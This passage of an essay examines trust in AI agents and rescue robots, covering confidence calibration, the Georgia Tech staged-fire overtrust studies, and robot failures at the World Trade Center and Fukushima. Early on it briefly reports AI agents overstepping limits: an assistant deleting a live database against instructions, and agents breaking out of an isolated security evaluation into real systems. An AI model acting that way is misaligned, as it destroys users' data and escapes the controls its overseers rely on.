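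The usual remedy for overconfidence is to recalibrate. If an agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the operator can read every 90% as 70%. After conditions change, the agent might be right only 40% of the time when it reports 90%, but an operator using the old correction would still read 70%. Training can help somewhat. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. After training on mathematics problems, the models were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions than models trained with earlier methods, but clear errors remained. Moving from mathematics to science and trivia is also a smaller change than moving from an office to a flood, because all of these questions have definite answers.

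As with the damage maps, a coordinator would learn more from checking a small random sample of the agent's decisions on the first day than from the confidence the agent reports.

### Exploring where mistakes count

An adaptive agent learns by trying things, and ARC-AGI-3 makes that easy and low-risk. The game doesn't advance while the agent reasons, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the agent can restart a failed level. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent that explores a hospital's records or a city's water controls could do similar harm in its first few actions.

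In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a true rate of 3% could still produce no violations in 100 trials, and OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about.

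Operators can make exploration safer by first letting an agent learn on a copy of the system. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to test the copy's isolation as carefully as the agent. Operators can also require a person's approval for irreversible actions, but this protects people only if the approver has the time and information to refuse.

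## People who followed a faulty robot in an evacuation

Someone leaving a smoke-filled office has little time or information to judge whether a machine is wrong. In 2016, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported on a staged fire in which a robot pointed the way out. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

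### The staged fire

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), the robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots?* describes a brightly coloured "Emergency Guide Robot" with red lights and white arms for pointing. An experimenter was steering the robot, though it seemed to move on its own. It went straight to the room for half of the participants and performed poorly for the other half, for example by circling in a nearby room.

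Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that, while the participant read an article and completed a survey, the team filled the corridor with harmless artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. Outside the meeting room, the robot was pointing away from the participant's way in, and its directions contradicted an emergency exit sign. According to Discover, it was pointing towards another exit at the back of the building.

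All 26 participants went where the robot pointed. Only 13 of them had seen it go wrong, so although all 13 followed it, the result is compatible with up to 21% of such people refusing to.

The team then tested other failures on another 16 people. Computerworld reports that five people saw the robot stop moving and heard from a researcher that it had broken down, but still followed it in the smoke. In another trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture piled up inside, and most participants did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. The first 26 people and the five in the breakdown trial all followed it, so among the other 11, six followed, two waited and three took the marked exit. These groups are too small to show which failure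 discouraged people from following the robot.

Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable, because it pointed towards a real exit and a guide robot might have information about a fire near the front door. People who had just watched it lose its way had less reason to think it had such information, but the earlier mistake had no visible effect on whether they followed it. The dark room result is clearer evidence of overtrust, though it comes from very few people.

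Most participants recognised the robot's mistake but followed it anyway. Wagner and colleagues had expected the mistake to make people less willing to follow. In their model, the risk of following is the loss if the robot is wrong multiplied by the probability that it is. For example, if the loss from a wrong turn is 100 units and a person thinks the robot is wrong 5% of the time, the risk is 5. If she accepts a risk of up to 20, she follows. If a mistake raises her estimate to 40%, the risk is 40 and she should look for another way out.

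Explaining why they followed the robot, some participants said they thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled it but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many said they hadn't noticed the exit sign because they were watching the robot. When the researchers asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had just done. If so, their answers are little evidence of trust beyond the behaviour itself.

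### The same kind of mistake on a screen

The result surprised the team partly because people had been much less forgiving of faulty robots in virtual buildings. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual, maze-like office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot led them straight to the exit, while a bad one took a long detour or stopped in a corner far from it.

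In one version, 106 people played for a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In another, 129 people had to act as if the emergency were real and would "survive" only if they got out in time. The table covers the people who used the robot in the first round.

| Version and first-round robot | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, good robot | 83% | 80% |
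| Bonus, bad robot | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, good robot | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, bad robot | 50% | about 35% |

In the bonus version, many people relied on a robot they said they didn't trust. Some said its help was better than none, and others were curious. In the emergency version, trust and reliance fell together. People were also warier from the start. In the first round, 70% used the robot, compared with 85% in the bonus version. Many who declined said they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

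The 50% figure may still be too high for a real fire. Of the roughly 30 people who stayed with a faulty robot in the emergency version, 13 gave curiosity as a reason, and few people would feel curious in a burning building.

The researchers chose failures that participants could easily recognise. In pilot tests, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not understand that a robot repeatedly hitting a wall had failed. The team dropped these failures from the experiment. The fall in trust therefore applies to mistakes that people notice, and a robot that leads people along a wrong but plausible route might lose much less trust.

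### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain why all 13 people followed the robot in the smoke. If seeing a robot make a mistake had halved people's willingness to follow it, as it did in the virtual emergency, all 13 would have followed in only about one in 8,000 experiments.

Time pressure alone doesn't explain it either, because both virtual versions had a clock, and people abandoned the faulty robot more often in the one that simulated an emergency. The change of task from finding a meeting room to finding an exit also doesn't explain it. Wagner and colleagues describe a later virtual study with the same sequence of tasks, in which a roundabout trip to the meeting room still made people much less willing to follow the robot out.

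The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Its appearance can't be the whole reason, since the robot in the virtual emergency also had a sign and waving arms. Physical presence may give a robot more authority. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books into the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video. In another study they cite, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory, and 13 of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb let it in.

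However, the most plausible difference is that the virtual experiments offered people a choice. Before setting off, participants had to decide whether to use the robot, and the emergency version told them that about half of people survived without one. The robot in the smoke only pointed the way, and a person who never notices the exit sign has no alternative to compare with the robot's directions, so her memory of its earlier mistake may not affect what she does. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such a situation may not involve trust at all.

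Participants may also have trusted the university rather than the robot. A volunteer can reasonably assume that researchers won't let a machine lead her into danger. That weakens the experiment as evidence about trust in robots, but office workers might make the same assumption about their employer.

The experiments changed several of these factors at once, so their effects can't be separated. A direct test would be to repeat the staged fire with a robot that asks, "Do you want to follow me or use the exit behind you?" If people who had seen the mistake then chose the exit, the lack of an obvious choice would be the main reason people followed the faulty robot.

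Wagner (2024) still reports, in a talk abstract titled *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots in stressful evacuations. Wagner was one of the original researchers, so this is not an independent replication, and the abstract gives no figures.

A real evacuation would also involve other people. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research finding that evacuees rarely panic and tend to form calm crowds that others follow. If the first few people in a corridor follow a faulty robot, those behind may go the same way without seeing it. The crowd could also help if someone at the front knows the building and walks towards the marked exit.

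### Losing and regaining trust

A system's performance generally affects how much people trust it, but only modestly. Robinette and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 articles on trust in robots, in which performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Differences in performance therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared).

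A single failure should also affect a newcomer more than an experienced user. Suppose someone starts with no reason to prefer one success rate to another. After s successes and f failures, the probability she should give to success on the next use is

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

With no experience, the estimated chance of success is 1/2, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. After 98 successes it is 99%, and one failure lowers it only to 98%, but it then takes another 99 successes in a row to get back to 99%. Slow recovery of trust is therefore not always a sign of prejudice against machines.

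The calculation gives every use equal weight. If the 98 successes were ordinary trips to meeting rooms and the failure occurred in the first real fire, the record for fires is no successes and one failure. Success on an easy task can also lead people to trust a robot too much on a harder one. A robot that finds a meeting room has shown that it can follow a map, but a safe way out also depends on where the fire is.

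In an emergency, people often have to work with strangers and unfamiliar machines, and must rely on swift trust, a provisional trust based on appearance, reputation and first impressions. Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues studied it in a former department store in Bristol (*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, 2024). They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to inspect an imaginary building for gas leaks after a fire. Each worked with two small wheeled robots, which experimenters secretly controlled. Participants could check some valves alone but had to call a robot to inspect damaged pipes.

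For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. Their tablets showed a warning about a possible communications problem, and when they called a robot, they got the reply "Robot is unavailable".

| Average per participant | Normal communications | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Joint tasks completed | 4.9 | 4.4 |
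| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

Participants who had the outage reported significantly less trust in the robots afterwards, but completed about as many joint tasks with them. They had no other way to inspect the damaged pipes, so they went back to relying on the robots without fully trusting them. The most common first response to the outage was to call the other robot, which the same fault had also cut off.

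In interviews, participants said they had partly regained trust in the robots. One said trust had returned to about half because the robot had shown it could suddenly cut out. But another, imagining a real gas leak, said no trust was left once a robot had broken it. The survey measured trust only at the start and end of the task, so it can't show how far trust fell during the outage or how much it recovered. After three or four failed calls, one participant began to question the robots' integrity as well as their technology. Others thought one robot was much faster than the other, although the two were identical and moved at nearly the same speed.

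The interviews also support the idea that people trust the organisation behind a robot. One participant assumed that the university would not have used a machine it expected to fail.

### Warnings, explanations and practice with failures

A remedy is meant to make people rely less on a system when it is likely to fail and more when it is likely to succeed. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers trust, such as a statement of how likely its plan is to succeed. He cautioned in this survey that nobody knew how well many assurances worked in practice, because their designers had treated trust only informally.

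Showing a system's confidence is among the better-tested remedies. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) cites an earlier study in which a confidence figure that changed with the situation improved calibration more than a single overall reliability figure. But people can stop paying attention to a permanent display. In another study the paper cites, a continuous reliability indicator did not reduce over-reliance until the researchers added a separate alert.

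Fukuchi and Yamada therefore built a method that shows the figure only when it is likely to help. A program predicts how likely a person is to rely on the AI with and without seeing the figure. The method shows the figure if doing so should bring that likelihood closer to the AI's estimated chance of success by a set minimum. The following example shows how this might work for a guide robot, using invented numbers and a minimum improvement of five percentage points.

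| Situation | Robot's estimated chance of being right | People who follow without the figure | People who follow with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fire drill | 95% | 90% | 92% | Gap narrows from 5 to 3 points, so no figure |
| Smoke detected on the route | 20% | 90% | 40% | Gap narrows from 70 to 20 points, so the figure appears |
| Blocked exit, missing from the robot's map | 95%, though really near zero | 90% | 92% | No figure |

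The last row shows the method's weakness in new conditions. The method can correct people's trust only if the robot's estimate of its own performance is roughly right, and whatever makes the robot's directions wrong may also make that estimate wrong.

The experiment used a much safer task, in which an AI tried to read distorted text in images. For each of 60 images, 52 people decided whether to let the AI answer or type the text themselves. As confidence figures became rarer, people's decisions stayed about as good when the method chose which figures to leave out, but got worse when figures were left out at random. The difference was statistically significant but small, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.035, meaning it explained about 3.5% of the variation left after accounting for other effects.

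The program that predicted people's choices had learned from 151 other people doing the same task with the same types of image, so the study did not test it in new conditions, although two of the four types were new to the AI. The researchers also excluded 39 of the 91 recruits for failing questions about the instructions, whereas an evacuation has to work for everyone in the building. The result is good evidence that well-timed warnings can replace constant ones in a familiar task, but it provides little evidence about how they would work in a first fire.

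Practice with failures could help people learn that a system makes mistakes. In the virtual emergency, one failure halved reliance. In the smoke, a failure minutes earlier had no visible effect, and neither did a researcher's plain statement to five people that the robot had broken down. Demonstrating a failure is therefore not enough, at least when people haven't practiced what to do instead. A drill in which the robot fails and participants must find the marked exit would teach them both that the robot makes mistakes and what to do when it does, so it is worth testing.

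Explanations seem more useful for restoring trust than for preventing overtrust. Most participants in Bristol thought good communication could repair trust, although this reflects what they said they wanted, not a measured effect. An explanation can also keep distrust from spreading. If the tablet had shown that the robots were still searching but could not receive calls, participants might have doubted the radio link without doubting the robots' ability to inspect pipes. Instead, it showed "Robot is unavailable", which some people found rude.

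The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the 2016 study's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or show clearly that they are malfunctioning. Perfect operation is unrealistic, and Discover points out that showing a malfunction is difficult if the robot can't detect its own mistake. A robot that does detect a fault should direct people to the marked exits, or switch off its lights and lower its arms while a loudspeaker directs them. If it just stops silently, people might stay in the smoke with it, since two of the 42 people at Georgia Tech stood waiting with the robot.

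In new conditions, the safest remedies are those that don't depend on the robot's own assessment, such as bright exit signs, practised routes and a person who can switch the robot off. These can also fail; for example, a sign can point to a blocked stairwell.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That is true, but the path has no trees for shelter, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but she may have asked the wrong question. She could have waited, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

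According to Benk and Sokol, calibrating trust in a system requires a way to judge whether its answers are correct, a standard that stays the same, and a settled list of goals and options. They call problems that meet these conditions small-world problems. In large-world problems, people may not know all the options or possible outcomes, and the hard part is working out what to decide. Relying on a machine is then just one of several strategies, which include following a rule made beforehand or moving in small steps that are easy to reverse.

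The staged fire supports part of this argument. If many participants never noticed the exit sign, their main problem was that they saw no alternative to following the robot, and trusting it less might have left them standing in the corridor.

Other researchers, such as Fukuchi and Yamada, prefer to measure reliance, or what people do, because it is directly observable. Benk and Sokol discuss work in which Guo and others judge reliance against the best decision an ideally rational person could make knowing the costs and probabilities. Suppose a robot's route is clear 80% of the time. People should use the marked exit if it is clear 95% of the time, but follow the robot if smoke has lowered that figure to 50%. Their trust in the robot could be perfectly calibrated at 80% in both cases, so calibration alone can't show whether they chose well.

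Outcomes alone also can't show whether following the robot was a mistake. People who follow it when the marked exit is the better choice will still get out 80% of the time, so judging each decision by its result would count most of these mistakes as successes.

Benk and Sokol object that the comparison with an ideal decision works only once someone has listed the options and their probabilities. That is true, but a building manager can do much of this in advance, because the exits are on a plan and engineers can test the robot's directions in drills. Evacuation is closer to a small-world problem than the hiker's choice is, at least until the fire creates conditions the plan doesn't cover. Someone must also estimate how often the robot is right, since the choice between 80% and 50% depends on it. Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters and that calibration is useful for well-defined problems,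 but they object to calibration as a general goal.

Their list of strategies also suggests a practical remedy for emergencies, when people deliberate little. People could follow a rule such as "use the nearest marked exit unless you can see that it is blocked, and otherwise follow the robot" without estimating probabilities. The rule would sometimes send people towards a hidden fire that the robot had correctly detected. Whether it is worth adopting despite this risk depends on how often the robot's information is better than the sign's, which drills with simulated blockages could measure.

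## Robots in collapsed buildings and damaged reactors

In the staged fire at Georgia Tech, people could have used a marked exit instead of following the robot. In a collapsed building or a damaged reactor, there may be no alternative to a robot, because a person can't fit through the gap or wouldn't survive the radiation. Even a robot that usually fails may then be worth sending. Rescuers have used robots at dozens of disasters since 2001, and records of that work give some idea of how often the robots fail, what stops them and how much human help they need.

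### The World Trade Center

Robots arrived at the World Trade Center on the evening of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who led one of the teams there and later directed the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), describes the first ten days in *Trial by Fire* (2004). By her account, this was the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Rescuers used them to look into gaps in the rubble, called voids, that were too narrow or too hot for people and dogs. A camera on a pole could see about two metres into a void, while the robots routinely went in 5 to 20 metres. Rescuers most often used a shoebox-sized robot that ran on tracks and received power and commands through a cable.

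Rescuers called the robots out eight times but used them only four times, in eight voids altogether. An average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, so the robots searched for roughly an hour over ten days. Murphy thinks they could have done more if the rescue teams had known about them, but the main limit was the site, where human teams often spent a whole 12-hour shift without getting onto the rubble.

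A piece of metal jammed one robot's track, and heat probably softened another's rubber track until it came off. Some robots sank into loose paper. Thermal cameras, which normally help to find survivors, were useless because the rubble was so hot. The only wireless robot used on the pile lost its radio link seven minutes into its run. Its team tried to pull it out by a safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered the robot.

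The robots found several sets of human remains and no survivors. Murphy considers them a success, mainly because rescue workers accepted them. That is a lenient standard from someone who helped run the operation, though judging the robots by survivors found would be unfair at a site where almost nobody was still alive. More worryingly, rescuers at the site identified only one of the three sets of remains shown in one video image, even after watching it repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others when they reviewed the tape later.

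### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The first ground robots inside came from bomb squads and the military. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, notes that the robots' tasks, such as opening doors and looking around, were routine for them. By contrast, a drone that normally tracked vehicles in the desert had to inspect reactor buildings. The operators also faced unfamiliar conditions. Murphy's *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* lists jet lag, stress, protective clothing and another major earthquake.

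Quince, a Japanese rescue robot, was better prepared. Its developers tested its electronics under radiation and its radio in a similar, undamaged plant. The radio test correctly showed that the signal would be unreliable inside the buildings, so they added a communication cable. In June 2011 Quince entered the Unit 2 building to place a water gauge in the basement, but a stair landing was too narrow for it. On later missions it measured radiation on the upper floors. In October the added cable failed, and the operators lost the robot inside the building.

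Later robots entered the containment vessels around the reactors, where the radiation is much stronger. One got stuck in Unit 1 in April 2015. In February 2017, operators withdrew a robot that was clearing a path in Unit 2 because radiation had degraded its camera. The next robot stalled when debris jammed one of its tracks. In July 2017, a small swimming robot photographed what was probably melted fuel in the flooded vessel of Unit 3.

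TEPCO, the plant's owner, must eventually remove an estimated 880 tonnes of fuel debris. It first tried to collect a sample in August 2024 but stopped before the device reached any debris, because workers had assembled in the wrong order the pipes that push it forward. A camera failure then caused another delay. TEPCO brought out about 0.7 grams in November 2024 and 0.2 grams in April 2025, together roughly a billionth of the total.

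### How often robots fail, and why missions end

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 models of ground robot in rescue and military use. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before something failed. One of the studies followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. They averaged eight hours between failures and were available for work less than half the time.

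If a robot fails at a constant rate, with an average of M hours between failures, its chance of working for t hours without one is

e^(−t/M)

A robot with an M of six hours completes a 30-minute search 92% of the time, but a 12-hour shift only 14% of the time. With an M of 20 hours, the figures are 98% and 55%. Most searches are short, so these failure rates alone would be tolerable.

The mean time between failures, M, depends on the conditions. On the night of 18 September 2001, two robots searched the same void at the World Trade Center, one after the other, and each failed after about six and a half minutes. If M had been six hours, the chance of two such early failures would have been about one in 3,000. Even allowing for this being the worst night, the void was probably much harder on the robots than average field conditions.

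*Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* lets the failure rate vary with operating conditions. Suppose a robot fails once every 20 hours on ordinary floors and once every half hour in hot rubble. If it drives across floors for two hours and then searches rubble for 15 minutes, its chance of finishing without a failure is e^(−2/20 − 0.25/0.5), or 55%. Applying the 20-hour figure to the whole mission would give 89%.

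The failure data are more than 20 years old. By 2016 CRASAR considered newer robots more reliable and much easier to operate, but it gave no comparable figure. The causes of failure may have changed less than the rates. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) lists unstable control systems, short radio range in cities, and parts designed and tested for a narrow range of conditions. People could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field, but that is little help if the robot is ten metres inside a void, where they may be unable to reach it.

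Missions also end for reasons other than broken parts. In *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, an interview in Emergency Management, Murphy says she reviewed 34 disasters and found 13 failures that ended a mission, about 51% of which she attributed to human error. The percentage doesn't quite fit the count, since seven out of 13 would be 54%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about a quarter to four-fifths. Murphy largely blames the designers for controls that didn't give operators the information they needed.

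Tiredness contributes too. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, a drone repeatedly hovered instead of taking pictures because nobody had reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the mainland. The pilots knew the drone and the task, and Murphy believes lack of sleep was the only thing that had changed.

Other missions end because the robot doesn't suit the site. *Managing Risk in Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Robots*, by Stormont and Allan, describes the response to a mudslide that buried 15 houses in La Conchita, California, in 2005. CRASAR brought two robots built for search and rescue. In one house, a robot lost a track on a lump of clay before it was out of sight. In another, the tracks got tangled in a shag carpet. Two years later, at a collapsed coal mine in Utah, a robot reached the bottom of a borehole but couldn't move through the almost liquid coal slurry.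 The hole then collapsed and trapped it.

Missions that end because of such mismatches are hard to count, since the categories of failure overlap. The failure on the carpet could count as a broken part, an operator's mistake or a poor choice of robot. Counts of failed missions also omit robots that never start one. Murphy (2010) lists robots that reached disaster sites but stayed unused, partly because their makers had not engineered them for the environment.

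### Remote control and autonomy

People controlled all the robots at the World Trade Center remotely. One person steered while a second handled the cable or rope. On each run, the second person pulled the cable about eight times to stop it tangling and helped the robot over or down obstacles about nine times. Some autonomous software existed in 2001, including a program that let a robot turn itself upright, but it didn't work on the models that rescuers used.

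Researchers had assumed that remote control would be needed only until autonomy improved. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* reports that responders prefer remote control for almost every task, because disasters are full of surprises and responders want to see them immediately and change the plan. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy says her team had expected all its robots to be autonomous but found that people and robots had to cooperate. According to her slides, operators turn the autonomy off.

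Drones now do more by themselves. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres studied 34 drone missions flown after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. The drone squads completed 30 of them, but only three missions had no recorded human error. Twenty missions used autonomous flight and 17 used manual flight, with three using both.

| Type of human error | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
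|---|---|---|
| Configuring or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
| Following procedures, such as labelling or checking data | 22 | 13 |
| All errors | 26 | 25 |

Autonomy seems to have reduced flying mistakes but not the total number of mistakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because autonomous flights were usually for mapping and manual ones for inspecting particular structures. In three of the four incomplete missions, the problem began with a bug in the autonomous flight software. Murphy and colleagues count these as human errors because the squads could have flown again with different software, but a stricter analyst might blame the bug.

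Murphy says robust autonomy must be reliable, show what it is doing and cover the whole task, not just the easy part. It must also indicate how likely it is to succeed, including its expected rates of false alarms and misses. Her example is software for finding flood victims in drone pictures, which didn't work when the season and the vegetation changed.

### Rehearsals and standard tests

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up its Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The final, in June 2015, had eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Only three of the 23 teams finished all eight within an hour, and many robots fell over. The organisers deliberately disrupted communications, but there was no radiation or real danger, and the teams knew nearly all the tasks beforehand. Finishing therefore showed only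 that a robot could do those tasks on that course, though a robot that fell there was unlikely to do better in a reactor.

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge required much more autonomy. In the September 2021 final, teams of robots explored artificial tunnels and caves inside a former mine in Kentucky, often without radio contact and with only one human supervisor per team. The two best teams each found 23 of 40 hidden objects in an hour.

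Three months earlier, an apartment building had collapsed in Surfside, Florida. In Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, Murphy asked why responders were operationally no better off than they had been 20 years before. The size of the robots is part of the answer. Many voids at the World Trade Center were the insides of hollow steel beams, 30 by 60 cm across, and a walking robot that can explore a cave may not fit into one.

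In the newer DARPA Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots assess casualties from a distance in staged disasters. The organisers know each casualty's injuries, so they can count misses and false alarms, which rescuers can rarely do at a real site.

Standard tests measure one ability at a time. NIST develops methods for testing a response robot's mobility, sensors, communications and controls, based on requirements that responders set. Repeating a test turns "it climbed the stairs" into a statement about reliability. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, n successes in a row demonstrate reliability R with confidence C if

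Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

The last column of the table applies if the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure.

| Reliability and confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reliability, 80% confidence | 8 | 14 |
| 90% reliability, 90% confidence | 22 | 38 |
| 95% reliability, 95% confidence | 59 | 93 |
| 99% reliability, 95% confidence | 299 | 473 |

A test team can cover the lower levels in an afternoon. But a mission combines several abilities. If it needs five, each 90% reliable, and they fail independently, the robot completes the mission only 59% of the time. The test course may also be too easy. Murphy judged the voids at the World Trade Center to be far more demanding than the NIST rescue course of the time, even though the voids were generally easier for robots than ordinary rubble.

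Recent trials use more realistic settings. In a trial reported in April 2026, Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, used drones, a robot dog and wheeled vehicles to detect, sample and clean up contamination in an empty shop. Some of the vehicles were autonomous, but people could switch them to remote control. Poor light and obstacles made the work harder, and Dstl notes that drones can struggle with indoor air currents and with walls of the same colour. The trial shows that robots can do these tasks in a shop, but Dstl reports no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably they do them.

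Emergency responders from several parts of the United States spent four days operating three commercial ground robots in simulated searches and chemical accidents. They assessed the robots on 20 criteria, such as ease of setup and video quality. The organisers had first surveyed 22 products, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Assessing Equipment for First Responders*. FireRescue1's *Inside look* dates the assessment to August 2025. Both trials kept people closely involved, which fits how responders have used robots since 2001.

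### When a 40% chance is enough

A commander choosing whether to send a robot needs to compare the likely result with that of the best alternative. Suppose, in an invented example, that rescuers hear someone tapping behind a narrow passage. Engineers need six hours to make the passage safe for a crew, and the trapped person has a 50% chance of surviving that long. A robot that delivers water and shows the crew where to dig would raise this to 80%, but the robot has only a 40% chance of getting through. If it fails, the crew can still go in after six hours as planned. The person's chance of survival is then

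0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 50% = 62%

This is 12 points better than waiting, even though the robot will probably fail.

The calculation changes if a failed robot gets stuck and blocks the only passage. Suppose the extra delay cuts the person's chance of survival to 10%. If every failure blocked the passage, sending the robot would lower the overall chance of survival to 38%, so the commander should keep it out.

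A false "all clear" can be just as harmful. Suppose nobody has heard any tapping, and the robot is sent to find out whether anyone is there. If someone is, it has a 40% chance of finding them. If it finds nobody, it sends back pictures of an apparently empty space. If the crew believe the pictures and move to another building, a person the robot missed might have only a 5% chance of surviving. The table gives the chance of survival for someone who is behind the passage.

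| What happens | Survival if the robot fails | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| No robot, and the crew enter after six hours | – | 50% |
| A failed robot leaves the passage clear | 50% | 62% |
| Half of failures block the passage | 30% | 50% |
| Every failure blocks the passage | 10% | 38% |
| The crew believe a false "all clear" and leave | 5% | 35% |

The robot's success rate is 40% in every row that includes it. More generally, let U be the chance of survival if the robot succeeds, F the chance if it fails, and A the chance under the best alternative. Sending the robot is better if its success rate is above

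(A − F) ÷ (U − F)

If failure does no harm, F equals A and the threshold is zero. The commander then doesn't need to know the success rate, which nobody can estimate well in a new kind of rubble. If every failure blocks the passage, the threshold is 57%, and an estimate of 20% to 70% is too wide to show whether the success rate is above it.

The harm from a false "all clear" comes from how the crew respond to it. If they think there is a 50% chance that someone is in a void, and a robot that finds 40% of people sees no one there, they should lower their estimate only to 37.5%. With a robot that finds 90%, they should lower it to 9%. Moving on may still be right if another building offers better odds, but the first void hasn't been shown to be empty. People followed a faulty robot in the staged fire, so a tired crew might well believe one too. Rescuers seem to know the danger. Stormont and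 Allan quote Murphy's observation that rescue workers refuse to consider fully autonomous devices that simply report whether something is down there.

A robot's safety measures can also block a rescue. New Atlas' *Versatile robot uses tracked flippers to traverse varying terrain* describes Athena, a 50 kg German rescue robot that shuts down automatically if it loses communication. The shutdown protects people near its powerful arm, but in a narrow passage it could leave the robot blocking the crew's path to a survivor.

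The best alternative may also be to send in a human crew at once. Suppose two rescuers could crawl through immediately and raise the person's chance of survival to 75%, but each had a 10% risk of dying. The expected number of deaths would be 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.45, compared with 0.38 for sending a robot that can't block the passage and 0.50 for waiting. If each rescuer's risk were below 6.5%, sending the crew would be better than sending the robot. This comparison counts all deaths equally, which some fire services might not accept. According to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), the Los Angeles fire department thinks the greatest value of its firefighting robots is keeping crews out of places they might not survive.

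Robots should be compared with what human crews actually achieve. In Haiti in 2010, a New York team of 82 people found six survivors in eight days, according to Murphy, or about one for every 109 person-days. A robot that finds nobody in most voids may be doing no worse than the people around it. In a reactor that nobody can enter, the alternative may be no information at all, so a probe with a 10% chance of success could be worthwhile as long as it can't get stuck in the pipe that the next probe needs.

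### A cheap trial first

A short trial can help if a robot's failure would block the passage. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the robot suits this kind of rubble. It succeeds 80% of the time if it does and 20% if it doesn't, so its average success rate is 40%. Sending it straight in gives the trapped person a 38% chance of rescue, while waiting gives 50%.

The team could first try the robot on similar rubble nearby, where a failure blocks nothing. If the trial shows for certain whether the robot suits the rubble, the commander can safely use a robot that they would otherwise have had to refuse. The team sends it only if it suits the rubble, so the person's chance is 66% in one case out of three and 50% in the other two, or 55% overall.

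Real trials are less certain. If a suitable robot passes 90% of the time and an unsuitable one 20% of the time, the overall chance is only 51%, so the trial would be worthwhile only if it took very little time from the rescue. It must also use rubble that resembles the real passage, since the team would learn little from a test in a car park.

The second attempt at La Conchita was a trial of this kind. Rescuers had already searched the house, so a failure could not delay finding anyone. When the robot lost a track in the carpet, the team pulled it out by its cable, and the rescuers concluded that such robots were not reliable enough to be useful. They learned this in a few minutes without endangering anybody. The cable made the trial reversible, but the broken rope at the World Trade Center shows that the lines used to retrieve robots need checking too.

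Murphy similarly recommends a warm-up area where operators can practise rusty skills or try a new sensor before the mission. She also advises against introducing new equipment or software during an emergency. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a mandatory software update from a drone manufacturer contained a dangerous bug.

### Using an unproven robot or refusing it

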